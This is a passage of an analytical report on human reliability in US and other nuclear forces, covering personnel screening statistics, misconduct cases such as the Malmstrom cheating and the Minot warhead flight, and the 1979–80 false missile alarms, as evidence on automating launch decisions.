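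These descriptions are 35 years old and are not evidence of what Russia, Britain, France or China does now. Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, was not part of the survey. Its officials say they run a personnel reliability program similar to the American one, but outsiders have little evidence to check how well it works. The Department of Defense manual requires NATO countries whose personnel have access to American weapons to run an equivalent of the PRP. Abrams found no published removal rates for Soviet nuclear forces, and Britain had released no figures on drug or alcohol incidents among its nuclear personnel. The statistical evidence on human unreliability is therefore American.

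### Removals from 1975 to 1990

Abrams compiled the American figures from the Defense Department's annual reports. These are selected years from the table.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

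The program shrank by 44 percent over the period. Abrams attributes this to a smaller arsenal, fewer storage sites and automated security systems, which reduced the need for guards. Automation had therefore taken over some nuclear work by 1990, but that work was far removed from the decision to launch.

Abrams attributes the falling removal rate mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drug abuse fell considerably, while removals for alcohol abuse rose. Surveys across the whole military also showed a decline in drug use, from 27 percent of respondents reporting use in the previous month in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the removal rate stayed close to 5 percent until 1983 and then dropped sharply in 1984. A deterrent could take a few years to work, but Abrams does not discuss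 the delay. He also considered whether monitoring had become laxer and found no evidence that it had. The removal figures alone could not settle that question, because laxer monitoring would also lead to fewer removals.

| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
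| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The reasons add up to 66,133 people, as do the yearly totals. The 66,503 printed in the article appears to be an error.

Negligence, the category that most directly concerns how people did their jobs, accounts for 8 percent of removals. Most of the other categories are signs that a person might fail in future. The table also combines guards, technicians, drivers and launch officers, so it cannot show which task a removed person might have got wrong.

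These figures also come from peacetime. Under the rules that Abrams examined, the PRP was "a peacetime program" that might be impractical to follow in war. In a crisis, unscreened people could end up handling weapons.

Yearly counts of decertifications after 1990 do not appear to be public. The Defense Department still collects them, and every service must report its removals by February 15 each year, broken down by cause, region and level of position. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the number of military personnel certified under reliability programs at the end of 2016, but that total does not show how many people lost their certification.

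News reports can add to the confusion because the military also uses "decertified" for crews who need retraining. After an inspection in March 2013, the Air Force decertified 19 missile officers at Minot in North Dakota. Ten of them had retrained and returned to full duty by early June, according to *Missile officer recertification program makes great strides* (Blais, 2013). The officers had apparently lost their qualification to operate the missiles, not their standing in the PRP.

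### The estimate of 1,900 unstable people

Abrams concluded from the 1990 total that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. The total does not support this, because it counts the people whom commanders caught and removed during the year, not those still serving.

To estimate how many unfit people are serving on a typical day, we would multiply the number removed each year by the average time, in years, between becoming unfit and being removed. With 1,900 removals a year, an average delay of one month would imply about 160 unfit people serving at once, six months would imply 950, and two years would imply 3,800. Abrams's figure fits a delay of exactly one year, but the article contains no data on the delay. Unfit people who were never caught would add an unknown number to any of these estimates.

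"Unstable" is also too strong a word for many of the people removed. Psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for 27 percent of decertifications in 1990, or about 510 people. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), a relative's death, bad debts or prescription medicine could lead to temporary or permanent decertification. A grieving officer may well need time away from the missiles but is not necessarily "unpredictable", although Abrams says all 1,900 must be considered so.

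In other ways the removals may understate the problem. In a 1988 survey that Abrams cites, 9 percent of US military personnel said they had used drugs in the past year. At that rate, about 7,400 of the 82,736 people in the PRP that year would have been users, more than three times the 2,294 whom commanders removed for all reasons. Screening presumably made drug use rarer in the program than in the rest of the military, so 7,400 is probably too high, but the removal figures are not enough to work out by how much.

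Commanders also had reason to ignore problems, because strict enforcement could leave them without people they needed. Abrams reports that units short of staff had used mentally unstable people for brief duties. Some dangerous people gave reviewers no warning. At one submarine base, certified sailors committed murders after reviews had found nothing wrong. A low removal rate could therefore mean that few people were unfit, or that commanders failed to find or remove those who were.

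### Why screening makes both kinds of mistake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a hidden problem that makes them unsafe for nuclear duty. The screening catches 80 percent of the unsafe people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The service would remove 80 unsafe people and keep 20. It would also remove 495 of the 9,900 safe people, so only about 14 percent of the people it removed would be unsafe.

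In general, if *p* is the share of people who are unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe people whom the screening detects, and *f* the share of safe people whom it wrongly flags, then

share of removals that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, nearly everyone is safe, so even a low rate of wrong flags produces more mistaken removals than correct ones. The table shows the results for different invented numbers, again for 10,000 people.

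| Invented case | Unsafe people removed | Unsafe people missed | Safe people removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% unsafe | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% unsafe | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |
| 9% unsafe | 720 | 180 | 455 | 61% |
| 1% unsafe, stricter screening (*d* = 95%, *f* = 15%) | 95 | 5 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 1% unsafe, removal only if two independent screenings agree | 64 | 36 | 25 | 72% |

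Stricter screening misses fewer unsafe people but removes three times as many safe ones. Requiring two screenings to agree before removing anyone spares most of the safe people but misses more of the unsafe ones. The PRP's rule that a reviewing official must approve each decertification is similar. But the two officials rely on much of the same information, so they are likely to share some mistakes, and the real benefit would be smaller than in the table.

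The example also suggests why the military had more success against drugs than it could expect against violence or severe mental illness. Drug use was common, and a urine test detects a substance in the body. Psychosis is much rarer. Abrams cites research in which 3.8 percent of nuclear submarine crew members needed a psychiatric consultation and 8 percent of those referred were psychotic, or about three in every thousand crew members. It is even harder to predict which certified sailor will commit a murder.

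Abrams wanted a physician to examine every candidate and the program to use standardized psychological tests. Under the current manual, medical staff still work mainly from existing records and do a new evaluation only if the records are inadequate. Psychological tests might catch more unsafe people, but they would also flag some safe ones. The same is true of Lin's proposed software for flagging worrying information about certified staff, which is a good reason to have a person review what it finds, as he requires.

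Screening is worthwhile despite these errors. In the first hypothetical case, it reduces the share of unsafe people from one in 100 to about one in 470. But every safe person who loses a job gives colleagues a reason to hide a problem or avoid a doctor, which weakens a programme that depends on people reporting their own problems.

### How well crews carry out orders

Strategic Command has a separate measure of how well crews perform one nuclear task. It appears in SI 526-01, a 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained part of the instruction through a freedom of information request and published it as *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025). Most of the instruction remains classified. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, explains the released part.

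"Command and control procedures reliability" is the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and take every action needed to commit a nuclear weapon, within the time their system allows. Timing starts when the command center transmits the message and stops when the weapon is released.

Testers collect the data from exercises. When possible, a flight test begins with a practice launch message so that it covers the whole sequence. Twice a year the Air Force runs simulated launches in which crews go through every step, including turning the keys, but no missile leaves its silo. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) requires testers to use typical personnel as far as possible and ranks realism second only to safety.

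Strategic Command uses the crew measure to spot deficiencies and trends, but leaves it out of its estimate of the chance that a warhead will reach its target. It calculates that estimate by multiplying the chances that the weapon survives until launch, works properly, penetrates enemy defenses and avoids hitting terrain. In doing so, Strategic Command assumes that the crew has received and carried out the order. To show why this matters, Hayes gives an invented example in which a missile has a 90 percent chance of working and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving and carrying out the order, so the combined chance is only 76.5 percent.

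The crew measure has several weaknesses as a basis for comparing people with machines. A broken radio link can lower it just as a careless officer can, and replacing the officer would not fix the link. Under the instruction, the services are supposed to estimate both the chance of receiving the message and the chance of acting on it, but they can choose their own methods, so results from submarines and missile silos may not be comparable.

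The measure also tracks compliance rather than judgment. A crew that paused because an order seemed wrong could miss the time limit and score no better than a crew that had fallen asleep. The measure covers only valid messages, so it provides evidence about positive control but not about negative control, which includes how often crews would act on an invalid message.

Peacetime tests may also be a poor guide to wartime performance. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis in which Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, argued that communications in a nuclear war would change from moment to moment as explosions disrupted radio signals and destroyed equipment, so a single probability would have little meaning. Hayes fears that precise-looking scores could give commanders false confidence and make a president readier to use nuclear weapons. False confidence is a reasonable worry, but Hayes offers no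 direct evidence that the scores have influenced a president.

The nuclear command system has worked well in peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system was so dependable. The released pages include grades for the radio link between airborne command posts and the missile silos, where 99 percent connectivity is satisfactory and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. Strategic Command withheld the equivalent figures for crews, including the scores, the number of tests and the thresholds for concern, so outsiders cannot compare the crews with a machine that might replace them.

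## Reported misconduct and error in nuclear forces

Because no removal figures after 1990 have been published, outsiders know about later failures mostly from official investigations and journalism. The cases below include murder, drug use, cheating, drunkenness and crews not realizing that live warheads were present, but none involved a wrongful launch decision.

| Case | Step of the chain | What happened | How it came to light |
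|---|---|---|---|
| Bangor, 1989–90 | Guarding, launch | A suicide on guard duty and seven killings off duty | The deaths |
| Taiwan shipment, 2006 | Storage | Weapon components sent abroad by mistake | Discovered in March 2008 |
| Minot to Barksdale, 2007 | Maintenance and transport | Six armed missiles flown by mistake | A crew at Barksdale checked them |
| Malmstrom, 2011–13 | Readiness testing | Launch officers shared test answers | Phones seized in a drug inquiry |
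| Carey and Giardina, 2013 | Command | Drunkenness; counterfeit casino chips | Investigations of each man |
| F.E. Warren, 2015–16 | Guarding | Guards took and distributed LSD | A Snapchat video |
| HMS *Vigilant*, 2017 | Submarine crew | Nine sailors used cocaine | Drug tests |
| China's Rocket Force, 2023 | Command, maintenance | Leaders replaced amid reports of corruption | Official announcements and leaks |
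| F.E. Warren, 2025 | Guarding | A guard shot a colleague; witnesses lied | The death |

Most of the people in the table guarded, stored or maintained weapons. The launch officers at Malmstrom cheated on classroom tests, not while operating the launch console. None of these people had the job of judging whether a warning of attack was real, and mistakes of that kind are found in the history of false alarms instead. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence for automating the launch decision.

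### Guards and submariners

The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 5,000 service members, of whom 1,024 were certified under the PRP. They looked after some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four violent incidents linked to the base between January 1989 and January 1990. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. In July a technician from the submarine *Alaska*, whose job was to help fire its missiles, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a reserve commander who had once led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed two people to death. In January 1990 a technician from the *Michigan* shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself.

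All four men had been through PRP certification, and two had shown signs of trouble. The Marine had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. The technician from the *Michigan* drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. The head of the US Pacific Command called this a "significant lapse in security". The Navy found no such failure in the case of the *Alaska* technician, and said its review of his records found no problem with his screening. Better reporting might have removed the first two men from duty, but it is hard to see what would have identified the *Alaska* technician.

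Colleagues also kept quiet at F.E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming, where a group of airmen took LSD in 2015 and 2016. Most belonged to two squadrons that guarded the base's weapons and missile fields. Some also used cocaine and ecstasy, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in CBS News' *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD*. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen. Courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD and acquitted two others. The ringleader received a year in jail.

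The Air Force did not accuse anyone of taking drugs on duty. But one airman admitted in court that he could not have responded to an emergency recall while under the influence. He had also used LSD in high school, and said his recruiter had told him to lie about it. A background check that relies partly on what recruits disclose can fail this way before the military begins to monitor them.

Standard drug testing could not have detected the ring's LSD use, because the Pentagon had dropped LSD from the test in December 2006, after only four of 2.1 million specimens tested positive over three years. The decision was a reasonable way to save money, but it helped the ring's members avoid detection for months. Investigators found the ring when one member posted a video of himself smoking marijuana, despite the leader's rule against posting on social media.

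In 2017, Britain's Royal Navy dismissed nine sailors from HMS *Vigilant*, one of its four Trident missile submarines, after they tested positive for cocaine.

The most recent American case also comes from F.E. Warren, where an airman in the base's security group died in a shooting on July 20, 2025. Two witnesses later testified that a colleague had drawn a pistol and pointed it at him "in a joking manner". Both pleaded guilty to making false statements about the death, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The shooting had nothing to do with the missiles, but it was a failure of basic weapons discipline among people who guard nuclear weapons.

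Automated surveillance can do some of a guard's work, but the guards at F.E. Warren also train to retake a captured silo by force. A month before the drug investigation became public, members of the ringleader's squadron demonstrated this for the deputy secretary of defense, who did not know that anything was wrong.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. The crew believed the missiles were unarmed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reconstructed the events in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

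The Air Force was removing the warheads from missiles at Minot and flying the missiles to Barksdale in sets of six, with each set mounted on a pylon under one of the bomber's wings. Before this flight, maintenance staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used every day. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and technicians had not removed the warheads from its missiles.

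The crew that opened the storage building was supposed to check every missile before any other work began, which should have taken about 45 minutes, but it did not do this properly and missed the warheads. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew then each had to verify the missiles again, and all three skipped the check. A convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then the error had gone unnoticed for 36 hours, according to a Washington Post account quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability*.

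Four separate groups were supposed to protect against this mistake, but they probably all believed that the missiles were unarmed, which gave each of them a reason not to look. The checks therefore had something close to a common-cause failure. The panel also found a deeper problem when it interviewed other crews, some of whom did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to physically inspect it.

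The procedures had been eroding for years. To save time, convoy crews had started hooking up the trailer during the first check. Placards and orange cones had once marked the pylons without warheads, but Minot had come to use only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors had not noticed these changes. Their readiness inspections sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft.

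A scanner that compared each missile's serial number with an up-to-date inventory would probably have caught the error. This is a good argument for automating some of the record-keeping at a weapons store, where a false reading would cause little more than a delay. But the mistake began because nobody had updated a record, and a scanner linked to that record could have reassured the crews. Even a scanner with correct records would have helped only if the crews used it. The panel recommended bringing back signed handovers and no longer storing armed and unarmed missiles in the same building.

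DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reported that the Air Force relieved three colonels of their posts, including the commander of the bomb wing at Minot. In March 2008 the Defense Department discovered that it had also mistakenly shipped nuclear weapon components to Taiwan in late 2006. The Air Force secretary and chief of staff both resigned in the aftermath.

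### Cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base, in Montana, operates a third of US land-based nuclear missiles. Between November 2011 and November 2013, launch officers there shared answers to a monthly test, often by text message. The test covered "emergency war orders", the messages that tell a crew which missiles to aim and launch. One text included a photograph of a classified answer.

The Air Force investigated 100 officers and cleared nine, according to its *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The other 91 had cheated or had known about the cheating and said nothing. They made up nearly half of the launch officers at Malmstrom, which had roughly 190 at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Nine commanders lost their posts for failing to supervise the crews, and the colonel in charge of the wing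 resigned.

Four junior officers, whom investigators called the "librarians", were at the center of the exchange. Three of them were also suspected of illegal drug activity (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). A drug investigation exposed the cheating when agents searching officers' phones found test material. Investigators thought the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The PRP required personnel to report colleagues' problems, but no such report had exposed the cheating in two years.

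These officers cheated to score 100 percent, because commanders used test scores to decide whom to promote. The pass mark was 90 percent, and Stephen Wilson, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that none of them had needed help to reach it. He may well be right, but scores obtained by cheating could not confirm it. Strategic Command ordered every launch officer in the missile force to take another test.

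Commanders did not know about the specific scheme, but investigators found that they had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, and in some cases had willfully ignored cheating, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. When a reporter asked whether investigators had asked individuals there if they had cheated, he said they had put specific questions to focus groups. An officer in a focus group has little reason to confess, so this was weak evidence that the cheating was confined to Malmstrom.

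Adam Lowther, who later co-wrote the "dead hand" proposal, was one of the seven investigators and described the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). He did not use the launch officers' misconduct to argue for automation. The tests were a poor measure of how well officers decode and check a launch message, so we cannot tell from the scandal how often a machine would have done that job better.

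In 2013 the Air Force disciplined four launch officers for twice leaving underground blast doors open, according to Defense One (2013). At Minot, 19 crew members had to retrain that spring, and a senior officer complained of "rot" in the force. Malmstrom failed a safety and security inspection in August, and the head of its security forces lost his post nine days later, according to the Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force*.

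### Senior commanders

In October 2013 the Air Force fired Major General Michael Carey, who commanded all 450 of its land-based missiles. Investigators had found that he behaved inappropriately while leading an American delegation to a nuclear security exercise in Russia. *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014) also mentions drunkenness. The same autumn, Vice Admiral Tim Giardina lost his post as deputy head of Strategic Command after passing counterfeit casino chips.

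Carey and Giardina were both more important to the command of nuclear weapons than any single guard or launch officer. Giardina had to be ready to stand in for the officer who would brief the president during an attack. But neither case involved a nuclear order. Carey was drinking on a foreign trip, Giardina committed his offense in a casino, and the military removed both men. Their cases are evidence that people can show poor judgment even after decades under observation and after passing every promotion board. Software that assessed warnings would not have corrected their behavior, although a system that relied less on one adviser's advice by telephone would have been less exposed to their poor judgment.

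Corruption in China's nuclear forces appears to have affected the weapons themselves. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Bloomberg reported the following January that American intelligence agencies had linked the purge to corruption and believed that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and some silo lids did not open properly. China has not confirmed this, and outsiders cannot check it. If the report is accurate, corruption had weakened positive control in a way that automating launch decisions would not have fixed, because the orders would have gone to the same defective missiles.

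### Burnout and boredom

Shortly before these scandals became public, the commander of the missile force asked for outside help with stress and low morale. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), a study by the research organization RAND, drew on discussion groups with 112 service members and 15 spouses at the three missile bases between December 2012 and February 2013. Carey was one of the study's sponsors.

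The service members completed a ten-question burnout scale from 1 to 7, on which an average of 4 or more indicates burnout. They rated their job stress on another seven-point scale. They also rated their agreement that they were often bored and that they enjoyed the job, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for some of the groups.

| Group | People | Burnout | Stress | Often bored | Enjoys the job |
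|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Junior guards | 20 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Mid-level guards | 17 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Cooks at missile sites | 5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Stress alone does not explain the burnout. Maintenance team chiefs found their work as stressful as mid-level guards did, but they liked it, were rarely bored and showed little sign of burnout. Launch officers and junior guards had great responsibility but little to do. Hardison and colleagues note that a mistake at three in the morning by an airman on a first tour could lead to someone waking the president. The cooks were not bored, but each worked for about four days at a time with no other cook to turn to.

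Staff shortages were among the most common complaints. Eleven of the 13 launch officers raised them in writing, and 12 criticized leadership or the culture of the force. The reliability program may have added to the shortages. Air Force planners had assumed it would sideline 8 percent of guards and 4.9 percent of launch officers, but an earlier Defense Science Board report had found that suspensions of 10 percent of the workforce were not unusual. Some participants said colleagues used the program to get out of work. Others said people avoided reporting problems because of guilt or peer pressure, which would leave commanders unaware of the people they needed to find.

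The study's volunteers may have had more complaints than the people who stayed away, and five cooks or 13 officers are too few to represent a whole profession. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commanders should weigh the findings against much larger surveys, one of which had more than 3,500 participants. Hardison and colleagues also recommended a larger, recurring survey. They did not test whether burned-out people made more mistakes or broke more rules, so burnout is a plausible but unproven explanation for misconduct. One participant said, "We just don't want to get in trouble," according to a draft quoted by the NZ Herald, and that attitude could lead to both mistakes and rule-breaking.

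### What the 2014 reviews found

After the Malmstrom scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an independent review of the nuclear forces. Retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey led the independent review, which the Pentagon received in June 2014 (Department of Defense, 2014). They concluded that the forces were still doing their job, but with such difficulty that they had no margin left.

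Welch and Harvey blamed much of this on a demand for "micro-perfection". Leaders wanted no mistakes, even in trivial tasks, and responded to each failure by adding procedures. Commanders could not follow them all. An inspector could fail an entire submarine or air wing over one person's mistake, even if it was not critical. Units therefore spent their time preparing for inspections rather than practicing the job.

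Tests had also drifted from their purpose. Sailors who ran submarine reactors told reviewers that they had to memorize checklists, though nobody should follow those checklists from memory when operating the plant. If too many people passed, examiners made the questions harder. The review found similar problems in the Air Force. It also examined cheating at a Navy school in Charleston, South Carolina, where an exam on reactor operation could decide whether a sailor became a chief petty officer. Reactor training is not part of the launch chain, but these sailors faced pressure very similar to that at Malmstrom.

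The career system also gave launch officers a reason to leave the job as soon as they had mastered it. A crew member spent eight shifts a month underground, while an instructor spent only two. Bomber pilots, by contrast, needed hundreds of hours in the air to advance, so they wanted to fly. Official figures often showed units as fully staffed because every filled position counted, whether or not the person in it was trained for the work.

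The response to the Minot flight had made some of this worse. The review found that the Air Force's inspection culture had accelerated after 2007. Welch had also chaired the 2008 panel on that flight, and the panel had recommended a continuing "no defects" culture. By 2014 he was warning that the pursuit of perfection was a danger. The two positions are compatible if leaders insist on perfection only where it matters, such as in checking for a warhead, and accept minor errors elsewhere. Evidently the Air Force had not made that distinction, and its response to an honest error was a system of tests and inspections that gave people a motive to cheat.

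According to the reviews, managers had partly caused these failings and could partly correct them through better staffing, sensible tests and more attractive careers. This makes automation a less obvious remedy for unreliable people. Automating a task may remove the person who fails at it, but the same managers would still buy, maintain and inspect the machine.

### How much goes unreported

Reported cases show that screening can miss people, but not how many it misses. The number of known cases depends on how often inspectors look, what drug tests detect and whether journalists obtain the records. The Associated Press spent two years getting records on the LSD ring through freedom of information requests.

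Even a thorough review can miss widespread misconduct. The Defense Science Board finished gathering evidence for its *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, also directed by Welch, in December 2012. By then, launch officers at Malmstrom had been cheating for more than a year. The panel still praised the force, as PBS NewsHour pointed out after the scandal broke.

Official misconduct figures are also hard to interpret. Hardison and colleagues found that the missile bases had higher rates of some offenses than the Air Force as a whole between 2010 and 2012. Courts-martial, for example, were significantly more common at Malmstrom in 2011 and 2012. But the missile force has many young airmen on their first tour, who get into trouble more often than older airmen in any unit. Commanders in a nuclear unit may also punish offenses that others would overlook. A single investigation of a ring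 using "Spice", a synthetic drug similar to marijuana, accounted for part of one base's spike in courts-martial. Hardison and colleagues did not have time to adjust for these factors. They still thought the figures should worry the Air Force, because a force screened for reliability ought to have less misconduct than one that is not.

How widespread the misconduct appears also depends on the comparison group. In 2014, Wilson said that 99.5 percent of his more than 25,000 people did their work with excellence every day. The 91 officers implicated at Malmstrom were fewer than 0.5 percent of that total but 48 percent of the base's launch officers. The 48 percent figure is more relevant to a launch, which depends on particular crews rather than the average member of the command.

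### Whether the safeguards held

The Pentagon maintains that these failures never endangered the nuclear deterrent. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (November 2014), Hagel wrote that both reviews had found the deterrent safe, secure and effective. Wilson said that the cheating had never put the force's safety or security at risk, and that the force was designed to rely on redundancy, standard procedures and teamwork rather than on perfect individuals. Malmstrom kept its missiles on alert by borrowing crews from the other two bases. After the LSD case, an Air Force spokesman pointed to the "multiple checks" that keep impaired airmen from reporting for duty.

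This defense has considerable merit. Someone who used drugs off duty still had to get past supervisors and partners to reach a weapon, and could not have launched one alone. A launch officer who had cheated still sat beside a second officer and needed a vote from another crew to launch. The public record contains no case of anyone getting past all these safeguards to cause a missile launch or a nuclear explosion.

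The official claim that the weapons on the Minot flight were never unsecured is less convincing, because the people around them did not know they were nuclear weapons and so had no reason to guard them as such. An airman at Barksdale later told investigators that five of them "did what we could" to protect the area until security forces arrived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. Every check at Minot had failed, and the error was caught only after the flight. The Defense Science Board said that the weaknesses behind the incident could have had much more serious consequences.

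Critics also object that several of the failures were exposed by luck. The cheating might have continued for longer without a drug inquiry in another state, and the LSD ring without a careless Snapchat post. Stephen Schwartz, an independent nuclear specialist, called the LSD case "another black eye" for the missile force. MacDonald, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that the many problems found by the 2014 review surprised no one. These criticisms apply most strongly to the checks that depend on people watching and reporting one another, and less to the coded locks and the need for votes from several crews, because none of these cases tested those safeguards.

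## False alarms: who made the error and who caught it

Warning officers, unlike the people in the misconduct cases, have to judge whether an attack is real, and false alarms are the best evidence of how well they do it. In the American system of 1980, an alarm could lead to three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine an odd signal. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have added the president.

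Two US senators investigated the warning system after two alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Duty officers held another 147, about two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. They called four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. Two of the four concerned real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two originated in the warning network's computers.

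### Simulated missiles on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff had been testing software on NORAD's live computer system, and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives this account from declassified documents, correcting the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Nobody could reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

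The display showed what looked like an all-out attack, the signatures of which Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, calls unmistakable. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which a White House aide passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers noticed within 60 seconds that the data conflicted. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on NORAD's screen. Brown wrote that officials conclusively dismissed the attack in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

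By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bombers prepared for takeoff. Brown was better placed to know, but he also wanted to show that the system had worked.

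Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. On March 5, 1980, a computer at a radar site still under test processed a simulated target as real. On March 6, staff at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. According to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the users quickly recognized the false data because they knew a test was under way. A general was also watching each test, and before the March 6 test, staff had given all the users 72 hours' notice and opened a shared telephone line.

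### The 46-cent chip

On May 28, 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The fault returned at 2:26 a.m. on June 3 and lasted much longer. This chronology comes from Hart and Goldwater and from Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on June 3 |
|---|---|
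| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and later 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had caused the alarm. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. The chip failed first, but people had designed a test message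 that one wrong digit could turn into an attack warning. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the false alarm to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so an officer could compare the two at a glance. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that users do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. If a modern warning center showed officers only the software's conclusion, they could not check it against the sensor readings as officers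 did in 1980.

SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, and followed them. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because the aircraft would have had very few minutes to escape in a real attack. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions.

One of the human checks also escalated the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

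On June 6, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Programmers had installed a modification after June 3 to catch this error, but it did not do so in time.

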